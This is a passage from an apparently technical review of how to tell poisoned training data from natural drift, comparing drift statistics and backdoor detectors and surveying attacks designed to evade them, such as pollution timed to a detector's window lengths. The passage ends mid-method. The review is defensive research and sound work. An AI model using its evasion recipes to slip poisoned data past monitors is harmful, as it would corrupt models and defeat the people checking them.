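If a company checks its data in batches of 1,000, each batch would contain about 10 of the new files, far fewer than the 61 needed for detection even when it tests only the right attribute. A test on the full month's data would still miss the smallest attack that worked for Severi and colleagues. They polluted 0.25% of the training set, which is 0.5% of the harmless files if half the set is harmless, so D would be at most 0.005.

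The KS test is a poor choice for this example, though. A count would show that no file had the new version number last month and 500 have it now. If both months came from the same source, each file would be equally likely to appear in either month, and the chance of all 500 appearing in the second would be 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰. That would remain significant after any correction for multiple tests. But every real compiler update would set off the same alarm.

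Counting also works less well against an attacker who uses common values. If 20,000 of last month's harmless files had some value and 20,500 have it this month, the difference has a p-value of about 0.001, so chance alone would produce one at least as large in about one of every thousand comparisons. That would be convincing if only one attribute were tested, but a test of 2,351 attributes would produce about two such differences by chance.

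Larger samples make smaller polluted fractions detectable, but they also make trivial drift detectable. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, the KS test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%. Few bankers would care about such a change, but it is the same size as the distance that the smallest malware attack could produce.

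### The population stability index

Banks rarely use the KS test to monitor their credit models, and this sensitivity is one reason. They more often use the population stability index (PSI), which divides an attribute's values into groups and compares the share of customers in each. If qⱼ is the share in group j when the bank built the model and Pⱼ is the share now, then

PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

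By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. These limits have little justification. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, pointed out that people use them without reference to the rate of false alarms or missed changes. The limits also don't adjust for the sample size or the number of groups, although both affect how much the index varies by chance. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, similarly criticizes another common limit, 0.2.

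In the example of the 500 files, the PSI can be almost anything, depending on how the company groups the values. Suppose it uses ten groups that each held 10% of last month's files, and the new version number falls in the top group. If the attacker took the 500 programs evenly from all ten groups, the top group now holds 10.9% of the files and the others hold 9.9% each. The PSI is then 0.0009, less than a hundredth of the lowest limit, 0.1. The attacker could pollute about 12% of the month's harmless files, or about 6,000, before the PSI reached that limit.

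If the new version number has its own group, that group was empty last month, so the formula divides by zero and the PSI is infinite. Software can avoid this by treating the empty group as if it held a file. With one such file added, the PSI falls to 0.06, which counts as no substantial change.

Du Pisanie and colleagues say that whatever value any drift measure gives, the company still has to find out what happened. Their example is a credit model that treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as high-risk. A new lender enters the market and looks up everybody's credit record for a marketing campaign. Every potential customer now has an extra enquiry, so the attribute shifts for the whole population, although nobody has become less likely to repay a loan.

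Solozobov added artificial drift to about 590,000 card transactions and tested a broader set of indicators on them, assuming that nobody yet knew which transactions were fraudulent. The indicators detected drift in the inputs in every monitoring period, but detected nothing when only the relation between the inputs and fraud changed. Feature pollution changes the inputs, so it is detectable in principle, but an attacker can keep the change small or spread it over attributes that the company doesn't compare.

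### Comparing all the attributes together

The KS test and the PSI, applied to one attribute at a time, miss any change in the relations between attributes. Suppose half of all files are large and half are signed by their developer. If at first only the large files are signed, and later only the small ones are, each attribute keeps the same distribution and neither test detects the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this by comparing whole files. It starts from a measure of similarity, k(x, y), which is typically 1 for identical files and close to 0 for very different ones. With x and x′ drawn from last month's files and y and y′ from this month's,

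MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

If the two months have the same distribution, files are as similar across months as within them, and the MMD is zero. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives conditions under which an MMD of zero also means that the distributions are the same. The widely used Gaussian similarity, which falls off exponentially with the squared distance between two files, meets these conditions.

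They also derive a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below α for any distribution. When k is at most 1, it is

√(2/n) · (1 + √(2 ln(1/α)))

For 50,000 files and α = 5%, the threshold is 0.0218. A polluted fraction of 1% can move the MMD by at most 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014, so the test would miss the polluted files even if they looked nothing like the others. This threshold is deliberately cautious, and engineers can get a lower one by shuffling the two months' files together many times and measuring how large the MMD becomes by chance.

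A lower threshold may not help much if the attacker changes only one attribute. Suppose all 2,351 attributes normally contribute equally to the squared distance between two files, and the altered one now contributes ten times its usual amount. The total rises by less than 0.4%, so the similarity between the files hardly changes. MMD responds to any kind of difference, but only very weakly when the difference is in one attribute out of this many.

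No test can completely avoid the trade-off between sensitivity and generality. Gretton and colleagues show this with a contrived example in which the new distribution consists of a million files drawn from last month's distribution, all equally likely. The two distributions are different, but more than half the time a sample of 1,000 files from the new one will contain no repeats, and it will then look like an ordinary sample from the old one. A test can guarantee detection with a fixed number of files only if it assumes something about the kind of change.

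The classifier two-sample test uses a machine-learning model to look for differences between two samples. The company labels last month's files 0 and this month's files 1, trains a classifier on half of them, and tests whether it can tell the months apart in the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time.

In the example, a good classifier would label files with the new version number "this month" and all others "last month". It would be right about all of last month's files in the test half and about 250 of this month's, for an accuracy of 50.5%. With 50,000 files in the test half, anything above 50.4% is significant at the 5% level, so the test would barely raise an alarm. With two batches of 1,000, the classifier would need 53.1% to raise one.

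Accuracy discards useful information here because it counts a confident answer and a lucky guess equally. The classifier is almost certain about the 250 files and is guessing about the rest. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead uses the probabilities that the classifier assigns. Its test multiplies the odds they imply by a known constant to estimate how much more likely each file is under one distribution than under the other. This would presumably make the 250 files stand out far more clearly, provided the classifier finds the right attribute.

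### Experiments on altered images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many of these tests on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images in ways such as adding noise, rotating them or removing a class, then checked how often each test raised an alarm at the 5% level. One type of alteration was adversarial, using tiny pixel changes computed to make a classifier give wrong answers. These were evasion attacks on an already trained model, so the experiment did not directly test whether drift tests detect poisoned training data. The results are still relevant because many clean-label attacks also use small, computed pixel changes.

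The best method ran every image through an ordinary image classifier and applied the KS test to the output probabilities, one class at a time. With 1,000 images, it detected 83% of the adversarial shifts. MMD, applied to images that another network had compressed, detected 40%.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this work in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. They ran the KS test on raw pixels and on random combinations of pixels, and MMD on raw pixels. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, neither version of the KS test detected any of the adversarial shifts, and MMD detected 7%, or one case in fifteen. The earlier 83% came from a method that the new study left out and was an average over both image collections, so the two results don't contradict each other. Where the two studies ran the same tests, their overall detection rates were close.

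The gap between 0% and 83% arises because an adversarial change alters each pixel very little but alters the classifier's output a great deal, as the attacker intended. The distribution of pixel values therefore stays almost the same. Feature collision also makes small changes to pixels and a large change to the representation, so a test on a model's outputs is more likely to detect it than a test on the images themselves.

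Drift tests can still miss pollution when it affects only a small fraction of the data. When only 10% of the images were altered, the best method detected 54% of shifts of all types with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers in such cases. Targeted attacks often pollute 1% of the data or less, and one of the feature-collision attacks needed only one polluted photo in 1,801. Unlearnable examples should be easier to detect because nearly every photo has been altered, but the company would need clean photos to compare them with.

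*Failing Loudly* also includes a way to judge whether a shift is harmful. An engineer takes the examples that the classifier two-sample test most confidently assigns to the new data, obtains their correct labels, and checks whether the existing model gets them right. If it does, the shift counts as benign. This is sensible for natural drift. In one of the paper's experiments, shift detection flagged photographs of objects from new angles, but the model still recognized the objects, so there was no reason to withdraw it.

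Polluted data would probably pass this check. It might well select the company's 500 files, which would help an investigator. But the files are harmless, and last month's model would probably classify most of them correctly, because only one attribute has changed. The damage comes after the company retrains the model on them. Rabanser and colleagues do not offer their methods as a defense against worst-case attacks, and they note that it is easy to construct shifts that disappear when a method compresses the data.

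Their tests also raised an alarm on the original, unaltered MNIST data. The handwritten sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The difference was harmless but statistically significant, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion.

Real business data contain many more differences of this kind. Pullu and colleagues also tested the methods on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, after adding artificial drift to a label they had constructed. The KS test raised an alarm at every point, even before the drift began. Two columns of identification numbers differed between the samples for reasons unrelated to the drift, giving a distance of about 0.20, while the drift produced only about 0.06. A fast approximation of MMD detected 80% of the stretches affected by strong drift, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it detected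 nothing when the drift had changed 0.3 to 0.6% of the labels. That share is similar to the polluted fraction in a successful malware attack, although the drift here changed labels rather than inputs.

### Finding the altered attribute

*Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) describes a network of sensors in which an attacker has taken over one or more. The attacker can replay the previous day's readings from a captured sensor. These have the right distribution, so a KS test on that sensor doesn't detect the attack. But the attacker can't see the other sensors, so the replayed readings won't match what those are recording now.

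Suppose two vibration sensors sit side by side, each with an average reading of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. When the second sensor reads 2, the first should read about 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A replayed reading of −0.5 would look normal on its own, but it is more than five of these smaller standard deviations below 1.8.

Kulinski and colleagues turn this into a test for each attribute. Let xⱼ be the attribute and x₋ⱼ all the others. The test checks whether the conditional distribution p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ), the distribution of one attribute given the rest, is the same in both samples. Estimating every conditional distribution separately would be slow, but there is a shortcut:

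log p(x) = log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) + log p(x₋ⱼ)

The last term doesn't depend on xⱼ, so the slope of log p(x) with respect to xⱼ is also the slope of the log conditional distribution. The method fits one model of p(x) to each sample and compares the slopes. A single pass through a model gives the slopes for all the attributes, and the attribute whose slopes differ most between the samples is the most likely to be polluted.

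In simulations with 25 sensors, one of them controlled by an attacker, the method detected the attack and identified the right sensor 96% of the time when the sensors were fairly closely related. KS tests on the individual sensors never did. The method's success rate fell to 13% when the sensors were only weakly related. If the sensors are completely independent, the method cannot work because there is no relation for the attacker to break. It also fails if the attacker controls every sensor, since the attacker can then replay a whole day's readings from all of them together.

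Someone who pollutes program files is closer to this second case, because they can see the whole file and choose values that go together. The stealthiest strategy of Severi and colleagues copied combinations of values from real harmless files. A cruder attacker who changes only the version number might leave other traces of the old compiler in the file, and a conditional test could in principle find the mismatch. But a genuine compiler update also creates combinations that no earlier file had, so it could set off the same alarm. The attacks also differ in scale, since the simulated attacker replaced every reading from the captured sensor, whereas the malware attacker alters about 1% of the files.

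Natural drift caused the most serious trouble. Kulinski and colleagues simulated attacks on real records of household energy use, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths. When they shuffled the records to remove any trend over time, the method usually detected the attacks. With the records in their original order, it raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was an attack, because the data were always changing. The researchers then set the threshold according to how much the data normally varied from one period to another, and the method detected only 9% of the attacks on the energy data, 2% on the gas data and none on the COVID-19 data. A more flexible model of the energy data raised detection to 63%, but only 55% of its alarms were correct, in a test where about half of the cases were attacks. The researchers conclude that without further assumptions it is difficult, and in some cases perhaps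 impossible, to tell a benign shift from an adversarial one. Others have since built detectors for that purpose.

### Drift hidden by its timing

Most drift detectors compare two windows of data, a reference window and a recent one. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, show that this arrangement can miss large changes however good the test is. They consider a stream that mixes two distributions, P and Q, in proportions that vary over time:

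Dₜ = f(t) · P + (1 − f(t)) · Q

The detector compares the average distributions of two windows. If f has the same average in both, the two windows have the same distribution overall, and no test that compares them will find a difference. The stream goes undetected if this holds for every pair of windows the detector uses.

For two adjacent windows of equal length that slide along the stream, f has to repeat once per window length. Suppose the company always compares the last seven days with the seven days before, and an attacker uploads polluted files every Monday. Every seven-day window contains exactly one Monday, so the polluted fraction is always the same. Even if all of Monday's files were polluted, which is about 14% of the total when every day brings the same number, the comparison would show no difference. But the attacker must have started before the monitoring did, because otherwise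 the first polluted Monday would raise the fraction from zero.

If the reference window is fixed, f must repeat in the same way after the reference period and have the same average as during it. If the reference window keeps growing to include all past data, f can vary freely during the initial period but must then stay constant at that period's average. Steady pollution satisfies all these conditions. If 1% of the files were polluted when the company collected its reference data and 1% are polluted now, the distribution hasn't changed, so there is no drift to detect.

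Hinder and colleagues also give a general recipe for building such streams. Each pair of windows defines a row of numbers, with 1/n for each of the n examples in the first window, −1/m for each of the m examples in the second, and 0 elsewhere. A list of mixing proportions v, one per example and not all equal, produces such a stream if every row multiplied by v gives zero. With sliding windows of two examples each, one solution is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The stream then alternates between P and Q, but every window contains one example from each.

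In tests on artificial streams of 1,000 examples, MMD with sliding windows of 100 missed periodic drift designed to evade it. The smallest p-value in each run was typically between 0.27 and 0.39, far too high to trigger an alarm. A fixed reference window of 100 also missed the drift, but one of 150 detected it almost every time. The attacker therefore needs to know the window length, and a defender can make the attack much harder by using several lengths. For instance, with windows of both seven and ten days, only a pattern that repeats every day would escape both comparisons. Detectors that look for any change within a single window, instead of comparing two windows, are not vulnerable to this attack.

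If a company compares whole months of data, its test gives the same result whether the 500 files arrived within an hour or over thirty days, so it discards timing evidence that might help explain where they came from.

Hinder and colleagues used the same mathematics to improve leak detection in a water network, where pressure readings also change with the normal weekly cycle in demand. The detector flagged weekends as drift when it used one-day windows, but with windows of exactly one week it mostly ignored the cycle and detected the leak. Matching the windows to an expected cycle also makes an attacker who follows that cycle harder to detect.

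An attacker may also want to trigger the drift detector. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that injecting corrupted data while a stream is stable will cause a false alarm. In systems where people label only a small part of the data, the false alarm can use up the labeling budget.

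## Can polluted examples be found by looking inside a trained model?

Looking inside a trained model can reveal the polluted examples from some attacks. A defender can train a model on the suspect data, then examine how it represents each training example or how much each example changes its answers. Polluted examples often stand out more clearly in these results than in the raw data, because training amplifies whatever helps the model match the labels. But the two best-known methods come from work on attacks that change labels as well as inputs, and such methods can mistake an unusual group of genuine examples for an attack.

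### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on photos of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained network recognizes real speed limit signs by their ordinary features, but the polluted photos by the sticker together with the features of a stop sign. The values in the network's last hidden layer, called its activations, should therefore differ between the two groups.

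Chen and colleagues' method records the network's activations for every training example and sorts them by label. Within each label, it compresses the activations to ten numbers per example and splits the examples into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centers. Because k-means returns two groups even when nothing is wrong, the defender still has to decide whether one of them is polluted. A very uneven split is one clue, since clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, or 70 to 30 at worst. Chen and colleagues had more success with a second check, in which they retrained the network without the suspect group and had it classify that group.

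Activation clustering separated polluted from clean images almost perfectly on handwritten digits with 10% of each class polluted, while clustering the raw pixels was only 59% accurate. Activation clustering made no mistakes on traffic signs and film reviews.

Every polluted example in these tests had a wrong label, and the retraining check depends on that. A network that has never seen the stickered stop signs will classify them as stop signs, which contradicts their labels, so the check flags them. But the security company's 500 polluted files really are harmless. A model trained without them would probably classify most of them as harmless, so the check would not flag those.

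Small groups are also hard to isolate with k-means. If the clean examples follow a bell curve, cutting them in half is a better split by the k-means criterion than separating a polluted 1%, unless the polluted group is more than about 8 standard deviations away.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of sorting examples into groups. For a class with n examples, the calculation runs as follows:

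1. Train a network on the suspect data and take the representation φ(xᵢ) of each example in the class.
2. Compute the average representation, m, and subtract it from each one.
3. Put the differences φ(xᵢ) − m into a matrix, one per row, and find its top right singular vector, v. This is the direction, with length 1, along which the representations vary most.
4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((φ(xᵢ) − m) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
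5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of polluted examples the defender expects.

The method assumes that the polluted examples are far enough from the others to determine v. Let ε be the polluted examples' share of the class, and suppose neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all the polluted examples from the clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. This condition requires a distance of about 11σ when 5% of the class is polluted and about 24σ when 1% is.

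This condition is sufficient, and smaller distances may also work, but natural variation can prevent detection. A polluted group at distance d adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the groups. Suppose the harmless files have a variance of 1 in most directions but 4 in one, because games differ a lot from office software. If 1% of the files are polluted, v points toward them only if they are more than 17 away from the rest. At smaller distances, v points along the difference between games and office software, and unusual games get the highest scores.

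Tran and colleagues added 500 mislabeled images with a small trigger to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. The attacks succeeded at least about 90% of the time. One round of cleaning left at most 7 of the 500 added images, and after retraining, the attacks succeeded about as rarely as they would against a network trained only on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels gave no usable signal.

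The method's results are less predictable when polluted images are correctly labeled. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on a class of 800 images with 100 polluted ones, all correctly labeled. The researchers specified which class to examine and used the method to select 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the selected images were polluted, whereas a random selection would have included about 15. The representations of the polluted and genuine images were barely separated.

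An older clean-label trigger was much easier to find. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that spectral signatures removed 94% of its 150 polluted images, while activation clustering removed a third. Spectral signatures left only about eight polluted images on average, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time. SPECTRE, a later version of spectral signatures that first estimates each class's normal variation in a way that outliers can't easily distort, removed all 150.

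### Nearest neighbors

Feature collision places a polluted dog photo's representation among those of fish photos, so the labels of its nearest neighbors can reveal it. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that finds the k training examples whose representations are closest to each example's, and discards the example if its label is not the most common among them. The method assumes that polluted images have representations near the target's class and that genuine members of that class outnumber them. If k is more than twice the number of polluted images, they can't form a majority in any neighborhood.

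Peri and colleagues tested this method on attacks that don't change the labels. Against feature collision, it removed 799 of 800 polluted images and 0.6% of the clean ones. Against the polytope attack, it removed all 510 polluted images and 4.3% of the clean ones. None of the attacks worked after the cleaning.

The method's success rate dropped when the target's class had less than about 70% as many examples as the others, though copying that class's examples until all classes were the same size largely solved the problem. Aghakhani and colleagues found that polluted images usually go undetected when they outnumber the images in the target's class. The method also weakens if the target belongs to none of the classes in the training set, because no genuine class then surrounds the polluted images.

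A trigger does not have to move an example into another class. The company's 500 files are harmless and presumably have other harmless files as neighbors, so this method would keep them.

### Feature strength

The methods so far examine where an example lies in the representation. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, measure what it does to the model's answers. They call any property that an input either has or lacks a feature, so "contains the trigger" is a feature, and so is "has cat ears". For a feature φ, let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with that feature when exactly k of its training examples have it. The example being judged is never among the k. The output is a margin, which measures how strongly the model favors the example's given label. The strength of the feature is the change in output when one more training example has it:

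s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the average margin on files with the new version number is 2.00 after training on 100 of them and 2.03 after training on 101, the feature's strength at k = 100 is 0.03.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of examples. They reason that if a trigger works, the output must go from low when no training example contains the trigger to high when all the polluted ones do. The output must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between.

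To estimate strengths without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much including each image in training raises or lowers the output on every other image. A set of polluted images should raise one another's outputs more than any other set of the same size. Finding that set exactly would take too long, so they ran many approximate searches and removed the 10% of images that turned up most often.

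Four of the eight attacks tested left the labels unchanged. These four reduced accuracy on images with the trigger from about 87% to between 42% and 76%. Cleaning restored it to about 84 or 85% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 3 percentage points. Spectral signatures did as well or slightly better on two of the four attacks but reached only 72% on the hardest. Activation clustering reached 51% and 57% on the two most damaging attacks.

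The assumption failed in one of the attacks that changed labels. The data contained so many polluted images that the networks fully learned the trigger from half of it, so one more example made no difference and the trigger's strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% fixed this, but a defender who doesn't know the polluted fraction would have to guess which size to use.

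### Attacks designed to avoid detection

Many defenses look good because they are tested against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied data sanitization, which means filtering out suspicious training examples. None of the existing attacks they tested could evade the filters. They then designed attacks that find the most damaging examples that still pass the filters. These attacks also place polluted examples close together, so that each one has near neighbors and looks normal.

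These attacks evaded detectors based on nearest neighbors, training loss, distance from the class average, and singular value decomposition (the calculation behind spectral signatures). With 3% polluted data, a spam filter's error rate rose from 3% to 24%. This wasn't feature pollution, because the attacker chose the labels as well as the inputs. An attacker limited to correct labels would have fewer options.

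Qi and colleagues challenged the assumption that polluted and clean examples form separate groups in the representation. Their attacker adds a trigger to images from every class, mislabels some of them, and leaves the rest correctly labeled. A network that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify the correctly labeled ones, so it has to combine the trigger with the other contents of the image. The polluted images then scatter among the clean ones in the representation. Keeping some correct labels also weakens the attack, so the attacker uses faint or partial triggers during training and the full trigger afterward.

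SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the polluted images in each of six older attacks, including one that left the labels unchanged. Against two versions of the new attack, it removed 7% and 0% of the mislabeled images, and the attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time. The new attack also needs some mislabeled images, but the correctly labeled ones hide them.

### Tests from 2026

*SAGE* compares defenses on seven attacks that leave the labels unchanged. Four plant a trigger in 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, which is 1% of the training set. Narcissus uses a substitute model to compute its trigger. The three "Wicked" attacks add fixed triggers to carefully chosen images. The table gives the attack success rate after each defense cleans the data and the network is retrained.

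| Attack | No defense | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Activation clustering nearly eliminated one attack and had almost no effect on the other three. FLARE, a method that examines every hidden layer, reduced the Wicked attacks to between 7 and 10%, but accuracy on clean images fell to about 50%.

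Unlike the other methods, SAGE starts with two polluted images and 20 clean ones that an expert has confirmed. It compares every other training image with these 22, using the representation of a network trained on a different image collection, and removes the image if the polluted ones get at least half the weight. Against the three attacks without triggers, it found at least 480 of 500 polluted images on average and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total.

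The same tests show that a defense can stop an attack without finding most of the polluted images, so a low attack success rate after cleaning is weak evidence that a detector works. EPIC, which drops examples during training if their gradients are unlike the others', discarded about 40% of the data in the gradient-matching tests. It removed fewer than 60 of the 500 polluted images, while discarding 40% at random would have removed about 200. The attack's success rate still fell from at least 75% to 10% or less. Deep k-NN did about as well after removing even fewer polluted images on average.

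### Genuine groups that look polluted

New but genuine examples can also form a small, distinctive group with a strong influence on the model. If the company's 500 files came from a compiler update, all these methods would give them the same scores as the attacker's files. Khaddaj and colleagues argue more generally that triggers can't be distinguished from natural features without further assumptions.

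The early papers tested classes with natural subgroups. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs. Both methods still found nearly all the polluted images. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a network has to learn the difference between a mislabeled image's true class and its given class, but doesn't have to learn differences within a class. This advantage disappears when the labels are correct, because a polluted harmless file and an unusual genuine one belong to the same class, and whatever leads the network to separate one from the rest also applies to the other.

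False alarms on clean data vary widely. When Qi and colleagues ran spectral signatures on an unpolluted training set, the method discarded 15% of the images, because it always removes a fixed quota. SPECTRE discarded 1.5% and activation clustering none. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 data five times, changing only the random seed. Activation clustering flagged nothing in three of the runs but 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. Tamang doesn't know why, but suspects that some networks separate natural subgroups, such as near-duplicate photos. Clean chest X-rays produced no false alarms in any run.

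To avoid false alarms, Tamang's version ignores any cluster larger than 35% of its class. When Tamang mislabeled enough images to pollute 10% of CIFAR-10, those images made up half of the target class. The method flagged nothing, although the attack succeeded 97% of the time. Spectral signatures did barely better than chance on the same data, for reasons that remain unclear.

Detection can work less well on other kinds of data. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports that activation clustering removed 24% of the genuine recordings and only 4% of the polluted ones. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the polluted recordings and 43% of the genuine ones, but the attack still worked more than 99% of the time. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of clean images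 split into two clusters at least as distinctly as sets that contained a trigger.

The errors can also fall mainly on rare groups. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) found that EPIC treats genuine examples from under-represented groups as strong outliers and removes them, lowering accuracy on those groups. Average accuracy can hide the damage because the groups are small. A defender can't simply exempt rare classes from cleaning, because an attack may do the most harm there. *RPP* (2026) found that unbalanced training sets are more vulnerable to triggers than balanced ones, in tests where the attacker also changed labels.

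These groups had been rare all along, whereas the files from a new compiler would be both rare and new, so they would have no confirmed clean examples. One result in *SAGE* suggests that the method could wrongly remove such files. When the confirmed clean images came evenly from all ten classes, the method wrongly removed about 200 images. When they came from the training set at random, so that some classes had few or none, it wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200.

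The company could not add to the confirmed set by asking an analyst to check a few of the 500 files, because the files would look the same to the analyst whichever history had produced them. This kind of check can work for photos, because an expert may be able to find the computed changes to the pixels.

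## Has any detector separated attacks from drift?

Some detectors have separated attacks from drift in experiments, but on easier problems than the security company's. The attacker changed labels or acted after training, and the drift was mild or artificial. When researchers tested drift detectors on polluted files with correct labels, the detectors could even help the attack, because engineers often train on the files a detector ranks as most drifted.

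### Filtering false changes out of a data stream

Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector to follow genuine drift and resist attacks. They distinguish two kinds of attack on a data stream. In the first, an attacker injects isolated bad examples, with flipped labels or altered features. These don't cause a false drift alarm, but they make the model adapt more slowly to genuine change. In the second, the attacker injects a group of similar examples that look like a new concept, which is a coherent pattern new to the data. An outlier filter will probably miss such a tight group. A drift detector may raise an alarm, and the system will then adapt to the false data. The company's 500 files would be a small group of this kind.

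To follow real concepts and ignore false ones, a detector must rely on some difference between them. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift takes up more and more of the stream over time, while attacks may come and go and usually make up only a small part of it.

Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reproduce the examples it receives. One layer represents an example's features, another its label, and a hidden layer connects the two. For each new batch of 25 to 100 examples, the detector goes through these steps:

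1. It passes each example to the hidden layer and rebuilds the features and label from there. The reconstruction error is R = √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σₖ (yₖ − ỹₖ)²), where x̃ᵢ and ỹₖ are the rebuilt values, and yₖ is 1 for the example's own class and 0 for the others.
2. It averages R over the batch.
3. It fits a straight line to the recent averages and takes the slope as the current trend.
4. It applies a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series of numbers helps to forecast another, to the trends before and after the new batch. If the old trend helps to forecast the new one, the detector reports no change. Otherwise it signals drift.
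5. It trains the network on the batch, so that the network keeps up with the stream.

The last step gives an attacker a way to corrupt the detector, so Korycki and Krawczyk added two safeguards. One reduces how much examples with extreme losses affect each update. The other gives every feature a noise model and an on-off gate. When the gate is off, the network treats the feature's value as noise and learns nothing from it.

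They tested the detector on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million examples. Six were artificial, with sudden, gradual or incremental drift, and six came from real sources such as network security and particle physics. They created isolated attacks by flipping the labels of 5 to 25% of the examples, and false concepts by inserting between 10 and 100 groups of 250 artificial examples. Each detector signaled when a classifier should adapt, and the researchers measured the classifier's accuracy.

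They call their score the relative loss of robustness and define it as the share of accuracy that an attack destroys, but they treat high scores as better. Their formula for averaging over the five attack strengths also divides by five twice, which would limit every score to 0.2, but the new detector's scores are all far higher. The numbers are probably the share of accuracy that survives the attack. The table gives averages over the 12 streams for the new detector and for WSTD, the best of the five existing detectors.

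| Attack | Share of examples with labels | WSTD | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 100% | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Flipped labels | 5–30% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| False concepts | 100% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| False concepts | 5–30% | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The false concepts did more damage than the flipped labels, although even 100 groups contain only 25,000 examples, about 2.5% of the shortest streams. With enough groups, classifiers using the existing detectors became less accurate than random guessing. This is probably because a drift alarm makes the system replace its classifier with one trained on the most recent examples, so a few hundred false examples at the right moment can do a lot of harm.

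The safeguards account for most of the improvement. Without them, the new detector did about as well as WSTD. Against false concepts, its average score was 0.35 with neither safeguard, 0.48 with the first, 0.60 with the second and 0.70 with both. Korycki and Krawczyk explain that the second safeguard, a noise model, can represent a whole distribution of bad examples, whereas the first works better on isolated ones.

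These are good results for protecting a classifier, but they don't show that the detector can identify an attack. The researchers measured the classifier's accuracy and did not report how many alarms came from genuine drift and how many from false concepts. A detector can do well on this measure by ignoring every small, short-lived group. Such a detector would probably ignore the company's 500 files in both histories, including the innocent one, where the company wants to learn from them.

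The attacks weren't clearly feature pollution either. Flipped labels are wrong by design. The generators that produced the false concepts also assigned their labels, which may not follow the original stream's labeling rule. If they don't, the false concept looks like real drift, which is easier to notice than a change in the inputs alone.

Ordinary drift alarms may not point to the corrupted examples. *Online AutoML* (2026) describes attacks on models that monitor networks of connected devices. The drift detector was EDDM, which tracks the distance between a classifier's successive mistakes. When the attacker flipped labels, the alarms did not clearly coincide with the altered examples. *Online AutoML* warns against treating observed drift as conclusive proof of poisoning.

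### Adding noise to a suspicious input

Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, look for a trigger by making random changes to the input. They start with a model that has already learned to classify malicious inputs as benign when they contain the trigger. If the changes overwrite part of the trigger, the model's output should move back toward "malicious". The output should change less for an input that is merely unfamiliar, because it has no trigger to overwrite.

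Let s₀ be the model's raw score for "malicious" on the original input. The method replaces the M most influential values in the input with values from a random malicious training example, repeats this 100 times, and averages the new scores to get s_M. It then computes

change = 100% × |s_M − s₀| / |s₀|

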